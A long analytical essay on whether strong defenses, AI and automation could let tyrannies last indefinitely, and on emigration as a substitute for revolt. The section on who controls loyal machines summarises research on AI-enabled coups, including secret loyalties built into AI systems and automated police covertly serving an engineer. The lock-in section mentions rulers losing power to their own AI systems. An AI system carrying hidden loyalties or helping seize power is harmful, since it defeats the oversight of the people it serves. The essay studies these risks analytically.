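Foreign powers have removed few dictators, and their record of creating democracies is poor. In *Forced to Be Free?*, Downes and Monten (2013) studied seventy twentieth-century cases in which one state imposed regime change on another, to find out whether the intervention itself made the country more democratic. This is hard to establish because states do not choose their targets at random, so a country that looks like a success might have democratized anyway.

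They found that sponsoring elections and other democratic institutions was not enough. Interventions had little success unless the target country already had favorable conditions, such as high economic development, a fairly homogeneous society and earlier experience of representative government. Advocates of intervention usually cite West Germany and Japan after 1945. Conditions were much less favorable in Iraq and Afghanistan, which are closer to the countries that outsiders are likely to target in future.

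However, intervention can remove a government that is killing its own people on a large scale, even if it doesn't produce a stable democracy. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and within weeks drove out the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people. In 1979 Tanzania's army removed Idi Amin, whose government was also carrying out mass killings in Uganda. Neither country became a stable democracy. A world of strong borders would lose this kind of rescue, which a count of new democracies does not include.

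Popular movements may lose less from a shield than armed rebels would. According to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth and Stephan's original data included a campaign as a success only if it won without material aid from abroad. Chenoweth also argues that mass participation and defections have mattered much more to nonviolent campaigns than the behavior of foreign governments. But the United States and the Soviet Union financed dozens of armed groups during the Cold War, and this support fell sharply after 1991. That drop cannot fully explain why armed campaigns now fail so often, because their success rate had been falling since the 1970s.

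Outsiders also intervene against free governments and on behalf of dictators. After a popular movement drove Viktor Yanukovych from power in Ukraine in 2014, Russia seized Crimea and fueled a war in the country's east. The United States helped install the Shah in Iran, Joseph Mobutu in Congo and Augusto Pinochet in Chile. A border that foreign powers could not cross would have protected Ukraine's new government from Russia, though it might have done less against foreign-backed plots inside a country.

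Strong borders don't stop help that a ruler has invited. Chenoweth notes that Saudi Arabia provided troops in Bahrain and Russia provided them in Kazakhstan. In a well-defended world, a dictator whose own soldiers became unreliable could still bring in troops from friendly countries, while the same defenses would keep out his opponents' foreign allies.

### Nuclear weapons as a ruler's shield

Nuclear weapons are the closest existing thing to a perfect defense against invasion. People who think these weapons keep dictators in power usually compare Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, when Saddam Hussein had no nuclear weapons, and his regime fell within weeks. Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. In 2011 NATO aircraft attacked Muammar Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels captured and killed him that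 October. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, and the Kim family still rules. In 2011 the country's foreign ministry cited Libya as a warning against disarmament.

The bomb probably makes the Kim family safer from invasion, but comparing North Korea with Iraq and Libya cannot show how much of the family's safety comes from the bomb. Nobody invaded North Korea in the half-century between the end of the Korean War and its first nuclear test. It had an alliance with China and enough artillery near the border to do terrible damage to Seoul. Iraq and Libya had no comparable protection. Libya was also far from having a bomb in 2003, so even if Gaddafi had kept his program, he might not have had one by the time he was overthrown in 2011.

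Libya also shows that the routes by which dictators fall are hard to separate. NATO sent no invading army, and the rebels were losing ground when the air attacks began. If Gaddafi had been able to deter NATO, he might also have defeated the uprising. A count that attributes his fall to only the uprising or only the air attacks understates how much a nuclear weapon could have helped him.

Nuclear weapons have not saved regimes from collapse at home. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991. South Africa's white minority government secretly built six bombs, dismantled them, and then negotiated an end to its rule. These cases fit the worked example, in which protection from foreigners alone adds only months to the average dictator's rule. North Korea resembles the later rows of the table, where a ruler who has little to fear from coups or uprisings gains years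 from deterring an invasion.

### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, survived protests by millions of people in 2017 and 2019, but American forces captured him in Caracas in a single operation in January 2026. However, power passed to his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, as interim president. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) reports that eleven months later she was still in office and nobody had set a date for a presidential election.

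Rodríguez has promised a vote, and her government has been negotiating with the opposition since August. In an October address she said she was the right person to lead the process because she knew the Venezuelan state from the inside, according to MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026). She has also presented an economic program that runs to 2040, according to Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez reveló plan que tiene para 2040 en Venezuela* (2026). The opposition leader María Corina Machado, who returned to the country in October, wants an election in 2027.

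Under a plan set out by the United States, Venezuela is to renew its supreme court by the end of 2026 and its electoral authority soon afterwards. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would open a six-month period for calling an election. The State Department expects the vacancy in 2027. The plan depends on Rodríguez giving up power at the end. The Rio Times found no statement from either government about what happens if the first step is late.

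By Geddes and colleagues' definition, Venezuela had so far changed its leader without clearly changing its regime. The old government's vice-president was in charge, although Washington now had a large say in what she did. The raid itself did not produce democracy, though the agreed route ends in an election and could still lead there. In Iraq, by contrast, the United States destroyed the old regime by occupying the country and dissolving its army and ruling party, at enormous cost. A defense that makes occupation too expensive but cannot stop a raid would let foreigners remove a dictator but not his regime.

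The political effect of the 2026 war on Iran is harder to judge. By March, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the Supreme Leader since 1989, was no longer in power, and HeraldNet lists him with Maduro among the long-ruling autocrats who have been removed. His removal alone does not show that the regime has ended. Geddes and colleagues treat the Islamic Republic under Ruhollah Khomeini and Khamenei as a single regime because the rules about who could lead stayed the same when Khamenei took over. By their definition, the regime has ended only if people from outside the circle of senior clerics and Revolutionary Guard commanders now choose the country's leaders.

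## Whether a shielded regime could last indefinitely

In the worked example, a dictator who could not be removed by foreigners, coups or uprisings still had a 2.4 percent chance of losing power each year. Regimes last about twice as long as their leaders, so suppose that his regime's yearly risk is half that, or 1.2 percent. It then has about a 30 percent chance of surviving a century, but about six chances in a million of surviving a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime must keep its yearly risk to about 0.07 percent. Lock-in, in which a regime or set of values persists for a very long time with little chance of change, therefore takes much more than good defenses against enemies.

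| Threat | How it affected past regimes | What technology might change |
|---|---|---|
| **Invasion** | Allied armies ended Nazi rule in 1945 | Cheap defenses or a nuclear deterrent could make conquest hopeless |
| **Coup** | Insiders removed more than two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's count | AI systems could replace officers and watch those who remain |
| **Revolt** | Crowds and strikes helped bring down communist governments in 1989 | Surveillance could identify organizers early, and automated police would not defect |
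| **The ruler's death** | Repression eased after Stalin and Mao died | Medicine could extend a ruler's life, or an AI system could continue his policies |
| **Drift in successors' values** | Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the Communist Party and then loosened its control | Lie detectors could screen candidates, and machines could preserve the founder's values |
| **Economic decline** | Stagnation helped persuade Soviet leaders to attempt reform | AI could do the work of people whom the regime represses |

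### Caplan on succession

The economist Bryan Caplan examined these threats in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Extracts he published on Econlib (2005) begin with the short lives of the main totalitarian regimes. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. After Stalin died, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people, and after Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule is inherently short-lived or the world was lucky. If it was luck, future rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

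Caplan thinks the answer depends mainly on succession. A founder may be a fanatic, but seeing how people live abroad demoralizes his potential successors. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, explains in its summary *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that news from freer countries showed new leaders other ways to govern and gave them a reason to try them. A regime could keep its future leaders ignorant of the outside world, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement toward world government, which would have no rivals and leave people nothing better to compare it with.

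This partly supports strong defenses, because if they keep many countries independent, some free ones will probably remain as examples. But Caplan's dilemma assumes that falling behind is dangerous, and a shield makes it less so. A country that nobody can conquer can isolate its future leaders and accept the loss of knowledge. A single well-defended tyranny might gain some of the stability that Caplan feared in a world government, even with free countries next door. It could not fall behind forever, though, because foreign weapons would keep improving and might eventually defeat its defenses, as siege engines defeated the Mohists' walls.

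North Korea is a difficult case for Caplan. Power passed from Kim Il Sung to his son in 1994 and to his grandson in 2011, and neither succession brought lasting relaxation, even though neighboring South Korea was much richer and freer. The grandson, Kim Jong Un, had reportedly gone to school in Switzerland. Exposure to a better system may do little to soften an heir who expects to lose his power, and perhaps his life, if he adopts it. Caplan's evidence for softening comes mainly from the Soviet Union and China.

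A reader who commented on the extracts thought that totalitarian states free of outside pressure could last for thousands of years, citing Egypt. But ancient Egypt had about thirty dynasties, with long periods of division between some of them. Its form of monarchy was very durable, but it outlasted many ruling groups, and those changes of rulers would have mattered to someone living under a cruel dynasty.

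In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admits this involves a lot of guesswork. 80,000 Hours reports the figure as the risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism and thinks the risk is much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would not be truly perpetual. Since Caplan's estimate only requires the government to last a thousand years, the two may disagree less than they seem to. His figure also doesn't cover the chance of a permanent tyranny in one country, which would not have to conquer or unite the world first.

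A tyranny that eventually ends can still do permanent damage. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if humanity is much more likely to collapse or die out when it ends than to recover. If the dystopia leaves humanity's prospects intact, he calls it a dark age. By this standard, one shielded tyranny among many free societies would usually be a dark age, though for the people inside it might last a very long time.

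### Whether a closed regime can afford to decline

Repression tends to make governments less competent. A dictator who jails and kills his opponents has more to fear from losing power, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over ability. They make worse decisions or are afraid to correct his. Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's forced collectivization were disasters of this kind, and neither ruler immediately lost his position as a result.

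Karpa and colleagues describe a related problem with censorship. A central government that silences all independent sources has to rely for information on regional officials and the security services, who can exploit this for their own ends. China's censors have instead tolerated a good deal of criticism of the government while removing posts that might lead to collective action, so Beijing can still learn from the internet about problems in the provinces without helping people to organize.

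Censorship and surveillance also make research harder, because scientists cannot freely exchange information or choose their subjects. Karpa and two fellow economists think AI may be a partial exception. Deep learning needs large amounts of data, and a state that watches its people closely can give domestic companies the data it collects. Their products improve the state's surveillance, which yields more data. In 2021 the economists could not say whether this advantage would outweigh the damage that authoritarian rule does to new ideas. If progress in AI comes to depend more on new ideas than on surveillance data, the advantage will shrink.

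More capable AI might let a dictator avoid the choice between loyalty and competence by giving him very able advisers with no ambitions of their own. But he would still need to want accurate advice. A ruler who punishes officials for bad news may also have his engineers adjust any system that gives it, leaving him as badly informed as before.

Even severe decline does not always bring down a regime. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Decline is more dangerous to a government that needs its people's work and taxes or has to keep up with foreign armies. Automation would reduce a ruler's dependence on the population, and a shield would reduce the need to match foreign armies.

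### Stored values and loyal machines

People do not reliably preserve values over long periods. The forum post *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* expresses doubt that any oppressive system could last more than a hundred generations. Chance in heredity, badly chosen marriages and the tendency of exceptional parents to have less exceptional children usually spoil a dynasty's plans within a few generations. One reply is that technology changes much faster than human biology. A world government might, for example, use genetic engineering to make people more docile.

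In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in more detail that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extremely long-lasting institutions technically possible. AGI here means AI that can do everything people can do that matters for running and defending an institution. Their case mostly removes heredity from the problem.

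1. Digital storage can preserve a detailed record of an institution's goals. The record need not be a written constitution, because it could include AI systems, or perhaps digital copies of human minds, that can judge how the goals apply to a new case.
2. Engineers can build AI systems that reliably pursue those goals.
3. Such systems can do the institution's work, including its policing and defense, so it does not depend on people who might change their minds.
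4. The systems do not age. Before a new one takes over any duties, others can test it against the stored record and reject it if its goals differ.
5. Many copies in different places can correct one another's errors, so accidents and decay do not gradually change the goals.
6. If the institution also has enough economic and military power to defeat outside threats, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer.

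This is a claim about what would be possible, not about what anyone is likely to do. The second and sixth steps depend on large assumptions. The second requires making a very capable AI system reliably hold a chosen set of goals. Nobody yet knows how to do this, and a ruler who got it wrong might lose power to his own AI systems. The sixth is most plausible if most of the world's powers have agreed to set up the institution. For a single country, it requires defense dominance to last through every later change in weapons.

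The fifth step has the firmest technical basis. Suppose each copy of the record has an independent 1 percent chance per year of becoming corrupted, and once a year the machines restore every copy to the version that most copies share. With three copies, the chance that most become corrupted in a given year is about 3 in 10,000. With five it is about 1 in 100,000, and with eleven it is less than 1 in 2 billion.

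These figures depend on the copies failing independently. If a single flaw had a one in ten thousand chance each year of corrupting every copy in the same way, adding copies would not bring the total risk below that. The stored values would last about ten thousand years on average instead of billions. Machines built to the same design may well share such flaws, and an attacker who found one could use it everywhere. Using different designs would help, but the machines might then interpret the founder's wishes differently.

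Preserving a regime's goals also conflicts with adapting them. A founder might order his machines to protect "the nation", and a few centuries later they might have to decide whether this includes emigrants' descendants or digital minds. If the machines can only follow his orders literally, they will probably meet a new situation they can't handle. If they can reinterpret the orders, their interpretations may drift. Consulting a stored copy of the founder's mind would reduce the drift, but the copy would have to learn how the world had changed before it could answer, and learning might change its opinions too.

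Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, called lock-in a weak point of his argument. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he describes his earlier discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years as "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that it relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. The later paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman covers storage and error correction much more thoroughly. But no institution has ever run on loyal AGI, so the argument has not been tested directly.

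### Who controls the loyal machines

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how such a regime might begin in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). AI could let a plotter seize power without the many people whose refusal to cooperate can now stop a coup. A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him, or someone at an AI company might build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a seizure of power.

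A dictator would face the same dangers after taking control. His automated police might be secretly loyal to one of the engineers who built them, and he would have trouble detecting it. He could order other AI systems to inspect them, but the same engineer might have built those too. Automation would therefore reduce the number of people able to stage a coup from thousands of officers to perhaps a few dozen technicians. The dictator could watch so few people much more closely, but each would be more dangerous than an ordinary colonel. Whether his total risk would rise or fall is unclear, and the long-term argument for lock-in holds only if it falls almost to zero.

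In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that total research effort now grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI's contribution rivals that of people, they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. One risk they name is that whoever controls superintelligent AI could seize power. Courts and legislatures would have much less time than usual to respond, and some remedies, such as power-sharing agreements, may work only if governments adopt them beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centers and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and giving many parties access to the best systems.

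If the forecast of a century of progress in a decade is right, a regime that hopes to rule forever would also face a century of new weapons in that decade. A shield that was impregnable at the start might be worthless by the end, unless the regime was also among the leaders in research. Permanent rule would be more plausible after progress had slowed, when no rival could expect to discover anything that changed the military balance.

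### Evidence from surveillance today

The best-known evidence that AI already helps an autocracy comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared reports of local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition technology and found that local authorities bought more of it after unrest. It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later protests, because the places that expect the most trouble may also buy the most.

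The economists dealt with this by using the weather, which local officials do not control. People are more likely to gather in the streets when the weather is good. They found that good weather led to less additional unrest in places that had already invested more in facial recognition. The companies that won these contracts also went on to develop more new software, including products for commercial customers. This fits the feedback between surveillance and innovation that Karpa and colleagues describe.

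The study gives good reason to think that surveillance can suppress local protest, but it offers limited evidence on whether a regime could last indefinitely. It covers only a few years, during which the Chinese government was not close to falling. Facial recognition in the street also does little to prevent a coup or to keep the next leader from disagreeing with the current one.

Karpa and colleagues cite research suggesting that better surveillance also lets a government reduce the risk of revolt by the same amount while spending less on the public. People may therefore become poorer as well as less free without the regime becoming less secure.

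Democracies use some of the same tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including American license-plate readers, British vans with live facial recognition and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It traces each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its present use, to find features that could help a government escape accountability or repress people.

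They found these features in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations, when they had expected large differences between types of regime. Examples include police access to centralized administrative records, data that identify members of vulnerable groups, and human reviewers who fail to carry out the checks meant to restrain a system. Centralized systems under security agencies often escaped formal oversight. In fragmented systems, so many parties shared responsibility that nobody was clearly accountable.

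Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation in English, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common these features are. They also did not measure whether any government became more secure. Their comparison matters most for free societies behind strong shields. A leader who wanted to end democracy in such a country might find much of what he needed already in place, and no foreign army could remove him afterward.

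Technology can also help the opposition. Ord points to the internet and encrypted messages as tools for rebellion, and thinks the balance between the two sides could hold or shift toward freedom. But he considers a shift toward greater control likely enough to take seriously. 80,000 Hours notes that totalitarian states usually fall because of war, resistance or failed successions, all of which are hard for any individual to influence.

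### Defense between star systems

The most extreme version of the argument is about other stars, where some people who think about the distant future expect that a settled planetary system could defend itself against any attacker. If so, whoever first took control of a system could keep it for as long as its star lasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse include races to grab resources beyond Earth among the challenges that rapid progress would bring. Such races would matter much more if nobody could ever take those resources from the winner.

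Distance gives the defender large advantages. An attacker has to carry its weapons and fuel for several light-years, while the defender can draw on the energy of an entire star. The nearest star to the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away. A projectile traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to cover that distance, and light from its launch would arrive about 38 years before it did. Even a thin cloud of dust could destroy the projectile, because collisions at that speed release so much energy.

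Speed also helps the attacker. At a tenth of the speed of light, each kilogram of a projectile carries as much energy as about 100,000 tons of TNT, roughly seven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Planets cannot dodge, and an attacker can predict their positions far in advance. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the warning time falls from 38 years to about two weeks, and the defender gets that warning only if it sees the launch. The claim that defense would win therefore assumes that the defender can detect small, fast objects and that neither side finds a much better weapon.

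Quigley's distinction between destroying and compelling applies here too, since destroying a planet does not free the people on it. To free the subjects of a tyranny around another star, outsiders would have to land forces and defeat its defenders without killing those subjects. An interstellar tyranny could therefore be safe from liberation even if outsiders were able to kill everyone in its system.

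Distance does not prevent a coup or stop the rulers from changing their minds. A distant tyranny would last only if it had also solved the problems that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe and could handle machine failures without outside help.

### Cruelty behind an unbreakable shield

A government with a sealed territory could hold prisoners in terrible conditions for generations, and outsiders who knew all about it could only protest. Pluralists accept that some societies will be bad, on the assumption that many others will be good. This trade-off is harder to justify if the worst society can keep adding victims without limit.

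Computers might also hide such cruelty. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it, so the computer's owner can run a program for someone else without learning what the data contain. If digital minds were possible and could suffer, someone could torture a great many of them in this way. The owner of the machines would see only their electricity use and encrypted data.

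80,000 Hours suggests that a tyrant might also find simulated people easier to control than biological ones. If they were about to overthrow him, he could reset the simulation to a point before the rebellion began. He could do this as often as he liked, and the simulated people would not remember having nearly won.

This worry applies only if computer programs can have experiences, which philosophers dispute, and if encrypted computing, which is now far slower than ordinary computing, becomes efficient enough to run whole minds. If the torturer uses someone else's machines, the owner can still turn them off despite the encryption. But the owner would need some reason to suspect cruelty, and might kill innocent digital people by cutting the power. If the torturer owns the machines and keeps them behind his own defenses, nobody outside can turn them off even if they learn what he is doing.

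A world authority that could inspect every territory and every computer might prevent this, but it would have the powers that Caplan feared in a world government. If it became cruel itself, no free society would remain outside it for its victims to flee to.

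## The right to leave as a substitute for revolution

People who cannot overthrow a government may still be able to leave it. Emigration requires no army or mutiny, so it could remain possible even where defenses make revolt and invasion hopeless. A person has an exit right only if she has permission to go, the means to travel and a place that will take her in. This right lets people escape a tyranny, and it may also restrain rulers, who have to treat people well enough to keep them.

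### Exit and voice

The subject's terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A dissatisfied customer, member or citizen can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes some people stay and complain when they could easily leave. Before the book, economists had mostly studied exit, while political scientists had mostly studied voice.

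Hirschman expected exit to weaken voice in most cases. If the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the public school loses its most effective critics, and its managers may welcome having fewer complaints. A dictator may likewise be glad to see his critics emigrate.

The collapse of East Germany made Hirschman revise this view. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) recounts how large numbers of people fled to West Germany in 1989 while demonstrations grew in the main cities, and how the flight and the protests together brought down the government. The sociologist Detlef Pollack, who followed the Leipzig protests closely, had pointed out that these events contradicted Hirschman's model. Some demonstrators chanted that they wanted to leave, and others that they were staying. Activists later told Hirschman that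 the second chant also meant "you won't get rid of us".

Mass flight probably encouraged protest by showing people how many others were unhappy. But it also split the opposition, because many dissidents thought that leaving weakened the movement. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, cite evidence that places with more emigration during the 1980s had smaller protests in 1989. This is compatible with Hirschman's revision. Years of steady departures remove organizers and break up their networks, whereas a sudden rush for the border shows those who remain that the government is losing control. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, bases a theory of collective action on this interaction between emigration and protest.

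### Exit as the basic liberty

Some philosophers go further than Hirschman and make exit the foundation of a free world. In a thought experiment in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick lets you imagine any world you like and put anyone you like in it, but its inhabitants can leave and imagine worlds of their own. If you exploit one of them, she can move to a world that offers her better terms. A world therefore lasts only if nobody in it would do better elsewhere, and each inhabitant receives about as much as the others gain from having her there.

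Nozick's practical version was a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities of any kind, including strict ones. He knew that real communities fall short of the thought experiment. Moving is expensive, people may not know what the alternatives are, and a community may try to stop its members from leaving. He also thought someone would have to make sure that children learned about other ways of life.

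Chandran Kukathas relies less on competition. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he derives the right to leave from freedom of association, since people who are free to associate with whomever they like are also free to stop. Because he trusts no authority to decide how everyone should live, he lets groups live by illiberal rules as long as their members can leave. He accepts that members may have to give up a great deal to do so. In his view, this affects what a person decides but not how free she is to decide.

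The blogger Scott Alexander turned the idea into a story in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). People who disagree about how to live settle on separate islands, each with its own laws. A central government prevents wars between the islands, deals with harms that spread from one island to another, and makes sure that every child hears about the other islands and that every adult can leave. Defense dominance would keep the islands from conquering one another even without a central government, but it would not secure the right to leave.

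### What a ruler can take from people who can leave

A simple model shows how much the right to leave protects a subject. Suppose she values life abroad at 100 and puts the burdens of leaving, including the fare, the danger at the border and separation from her family, at 30. A ruler who wants to keep her must then give her a life worth at least 70. If she produces 120, he can keep up to 50.

Now suppose the ruler spends 5 per subject to fortify the border, which raises the cost of leaving to 60. He can then let a subject's life fall to 40 and keep 80, or 75 after paying for the border. In general, he can worsen a subject's life by as much as leaving would cost her, and he gains one unit for each unit he adds to that cost.

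Lies about foreign countries work the same way, because she decides based on what she believes. If she thinks life abroad is worth only 60 and leaving costs 30, he can keep her by offering a life worth 30.

The threat of revolt limits how much a ruler can gain by making it harder to leave. If subjects would rise up and win whenever their lives fell below 60, he would gain nothing by raising the cost of leaving above 40. An automated police force that made revolt hopeless would remove that limit, and a higher wall would then be worth building. So the force that takes away his subjects' ability to revolt also gives the ruler more reason to close the border.

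People also differ in how hard it is for them to leave. In a hypothetical group of 100 subjects who all value life abroad at 100, the burden of leaving is 10 for each of ten professionals with contacts abroad, 30 for each of thirty young workers, and 80 for each of sixty people with small children or aging parents.

| How the ruler treats his subjects | Who stays | What he keeps if everyone produces 120 | What he keeps if each professional produces 500 |
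|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone gets a life worth 90** | All 100 | 3,000 | 6,800 |
| **Everyone gets a life worth 70** | All but the professionals | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| **Everyone gets a life worth 20** | The sixty with families | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| **Each gets just enough to stay** | All 100 | 7,800 | 11,600 |

If everyone is equally productive and the ruler has to treat them all alike, he does best to let the forty professionals leave and exploit the sixty parents who can't. The departures don't help those who stay. If the professionals are valuable enough, he does best to treat everyone well in order to keep them, so their mobility protects the whole population. But if he can make a separate offer to each person, he gives the professionals good lives and the parents terrible ones, and the parents lose that protection.

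The model also leaves out subjects whom the ruler would rather lose. If an organizer produces 120 but is likely to cause 300 worth of trouble, the ruler gains when she leaves.

### How East Germany chose its emigrants

In its early years, East Germany's government allowed free exit, partly to rid itself of what it called fascist remnants. About 2.7 million people left over a dozen years, or about 15 percent of the 1949 population, and the young and well educated were especially likely to go. The government responded by making it harder to leave. After it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, it let out about 25,000 people a year, roughly a ninth of the earlier average, and far fewer left without permission.

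To find out how officials chose these emigrants, Michel and colleagues drew a random sample of 540 East Berlin application files that were open at some point in the 1980s. The files include failed applications, so the researchers could compare applicants who were allowed to leave with those who were not.

Officials approved 29 percent of first applications. Active opposition, such as joining a protest or contacting a Western politician, raised the chance of approval by about 12 percentage points, a relative increase of about half. People over sixty had a more than 60 percent chance of approval, compared with about 25 percent for everyone else. Professionals were less than half as likely to be approved as the unemployed. This roughly matches the model's prediction that a ruler who can deal with people individually will keep the productive and let pensioners and troublemakers leave.

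Rewarding opposition with an exit permit could have encouraged many others to feign it, so the government punished people who applied. Suppose leaving is worth 100 to a committed dissident and 30 to someone who mainly wants a better apartment. If both would rate the punishment for applying at minus 50, only the dissident will apply. In the sample, active opposition raised the chance of approval, but it also raised the chance of surveillance or imprisonment by about 15 percentage points. Officials also offered applicants better housing or jobs if they withdrew. The link between opposition and approval was nearly three times as strong among people on their fourth or later application, who had shown that neither punishment nor bribes would stop them.

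The sample covers a single city, and not every result fits the main finding. Applicants' education and industry made no clear difference, although a government worried about losing skilled people should have cared about both. But documents from the leadership support the finding. In 1976 the interior minister said privately that people with a "hostile, negative attitude" who kept applying should be allowed to emigrate. Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, the state security service, complained that political prisoners were eating the country's food and asked why they shouldn't leave.

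The policy was hard to control. In 1984 the government released tens of thousands of people, which badly weakened opposition groups, but applications then quadrupled and officials had to cut back. The policy also depended on other socialist countries stopping East Germans from escaping, and in 1989 many escaped through countries that no longer did. Even on the night the Wall opened, officials told the commander of one crossing to let the most aggressive people through and stamp their papers so they could not return. Selective emigration was a slow version of what Bertolt Brecht had described in a poem after the 1953 uprising, when he asked whether it would be simpler for the government to dissolve the people and elect another.

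### Cuba and the Mariel boatlift

Fidel Castro's government did something similar on a larger scale in 1980, when it let about 125,000 Cubans leave for the United States from the port of Mariel. According to Michel and colleagues, the government chose several thousand current and former political prisoners and about 10,000 people who had occupied the Peruvian embassy. It also sent some criminals and people with mental or chronic illnesses, whom the United States would have to care for. Other citizens could apply only if a relative came from the United States to collect them.

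Leaving was unpleasant even for people the government wanted gone. Mobs beat people who applied to leave and threw eggs at them, and the authorities called these attacks "acts of repudiation". One man remembers his teacher ordering his class to vandalize the homes of families who were trying to leave.

Exiles can continue their opposition from abroad, but even a large and well-connected diaspora may be unable to bring down a government that has no impregnable shield. In 1961 the United States armed a brigade of Cuban exiles and landed it at the Bay of Pigs, where Cuban forces defeated it. The exile community has lobbied effectively in Washington for more than sixty years, but the Communist government has remained in power. Emigration may have helped it survive, but so did Soviet subsidies and a strong security service, and nobody knows what the emigrants would have done if they had stayed.

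### Whether departures help those who stay

Comparisons across many countries suggest that emigration's effect on an autocracy depends on where people go. Simply comparing autocracies with high and low emigration could mislead, because a failing government may cause both emigration and its own collapse. *Restraining the Huddled Masses* (Miller and Peters, 2018) therefore used fifty years of migration data to estimate how many people would leave each country, and where they would go, given its geography and other conditions outside the ruler's control. Countries whose emigrants went disproportionately to democracies were more likely to become democracies. Autocratic governments were more likely to survive where economic migration predominated.

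*Exit during crisis* (2009) examines up to 122 authoritarian regimes from 1946 to 2002. Economic crises did less to bring about democracy where people had attractive places to go, apparently because people who might have protested left instead. One of its measures of exit options is the income of neighboring countries, but a rich neighbor may also prop up a dictatorship with trade and loans. *Emigration and Political Contestation* finds that emigration reduces political violence at home. This may save lives, but it may also keep a bad government in office.

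The political scientist Emily Sellars has studied the effect within Mexico. After the Mexican Revolution, peasants could petition for land from large estates, but landowners often attacked those who did. Many people emigrated to the United States instead, until the stock market crash of 1929 closed that route for reasons unrelated to village politics. Sellars (2016) found that land reform lagged behind in high-emigration areas compared with low-emigration areas before 1929, and that the pattern reversed after 1930.

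In a summary published by the University of Oxford, Sellars argues that people who can leave are less willing to take risks for change at home. She adds that their neighbors, including those with no chance of leaving, then expect a campaign to fail and stay out of it too. For this reason, governments and landowners were often happy to see workers go. Her book, *The Politics of Exit* (2026), extends the argument over a century of Mexican history.

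Evidence from Sweden supports the opposite view. The Cato Institute describes a study by Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz of the great emigration to America in the nineteenth century. They estimated its effects by comparing places by the harshness of their winters in the late 1860s and their distance from the nearest port. They found that emigration gave the people who stayed more power against local elites, and led to stronger unions and fewer privileges for landlords. On the World Bank's blog, they suggest that workers could defy their employers because they had somewhere to go if the employers retaliated, and that employers gave way more easily because they feared losing labor.

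Elites in Sweden and Mexico wanted different things. Swedish employers needed their workers and lost money when they left. Mexican landowners wanted to keep their land, and a peasant who emigrated could no longer claim it. Exit therefore restrains rulers who depend on their people, but may help rulers who don't. Automation reduces that dependence, so it also weakens the protection that exit gives.

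But the Mexican result does not show that open borders would be a mistake in an impregnable tyranny. Closing the border helped peasants because the government had a procedure for giving them land and could be persuaded to use it. *Seminar Summary* (Frim-Abrams, 2024) reports that Sellars contrasted this with El Salvador, where organizers faced severe repression and the state offered no way to settle the conflict. If protest has no chance of success, people who leave lose little by abandoning it.

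### People who cannot use the right

The philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in a 2002 essay on "realistic rights of exit" that the people with the most reason to leave a group are often the least able to. Her main example was women in patriarchal cultures and religions. A girl who gets little schooling, marries young and learns from childhood that obedience is part of who she is may never seriously consider leaving. If she does leave, she may have no income and may lose her children.

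In the model's terms, she is among the sixty whom the ruler treats worst. Okin added that people who cannot credibly threaten to leave also have less influence over the group's rules, so a formal right to leave may give more power to the men who least need it. This is a serious problem for Kukathas, who counts her as free however hard it would be for her to leave. Nozick and Alexander can reply that someone should teach every child about the alternatives, but that would require a hostile government to let the teachers in.

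A ruler can also exploit family ties deliberately. North Korea has punished the relatives of people who escape, which can deter even someone willing to risk her own life. A ruler who does this can guard some parts of the border less closely.

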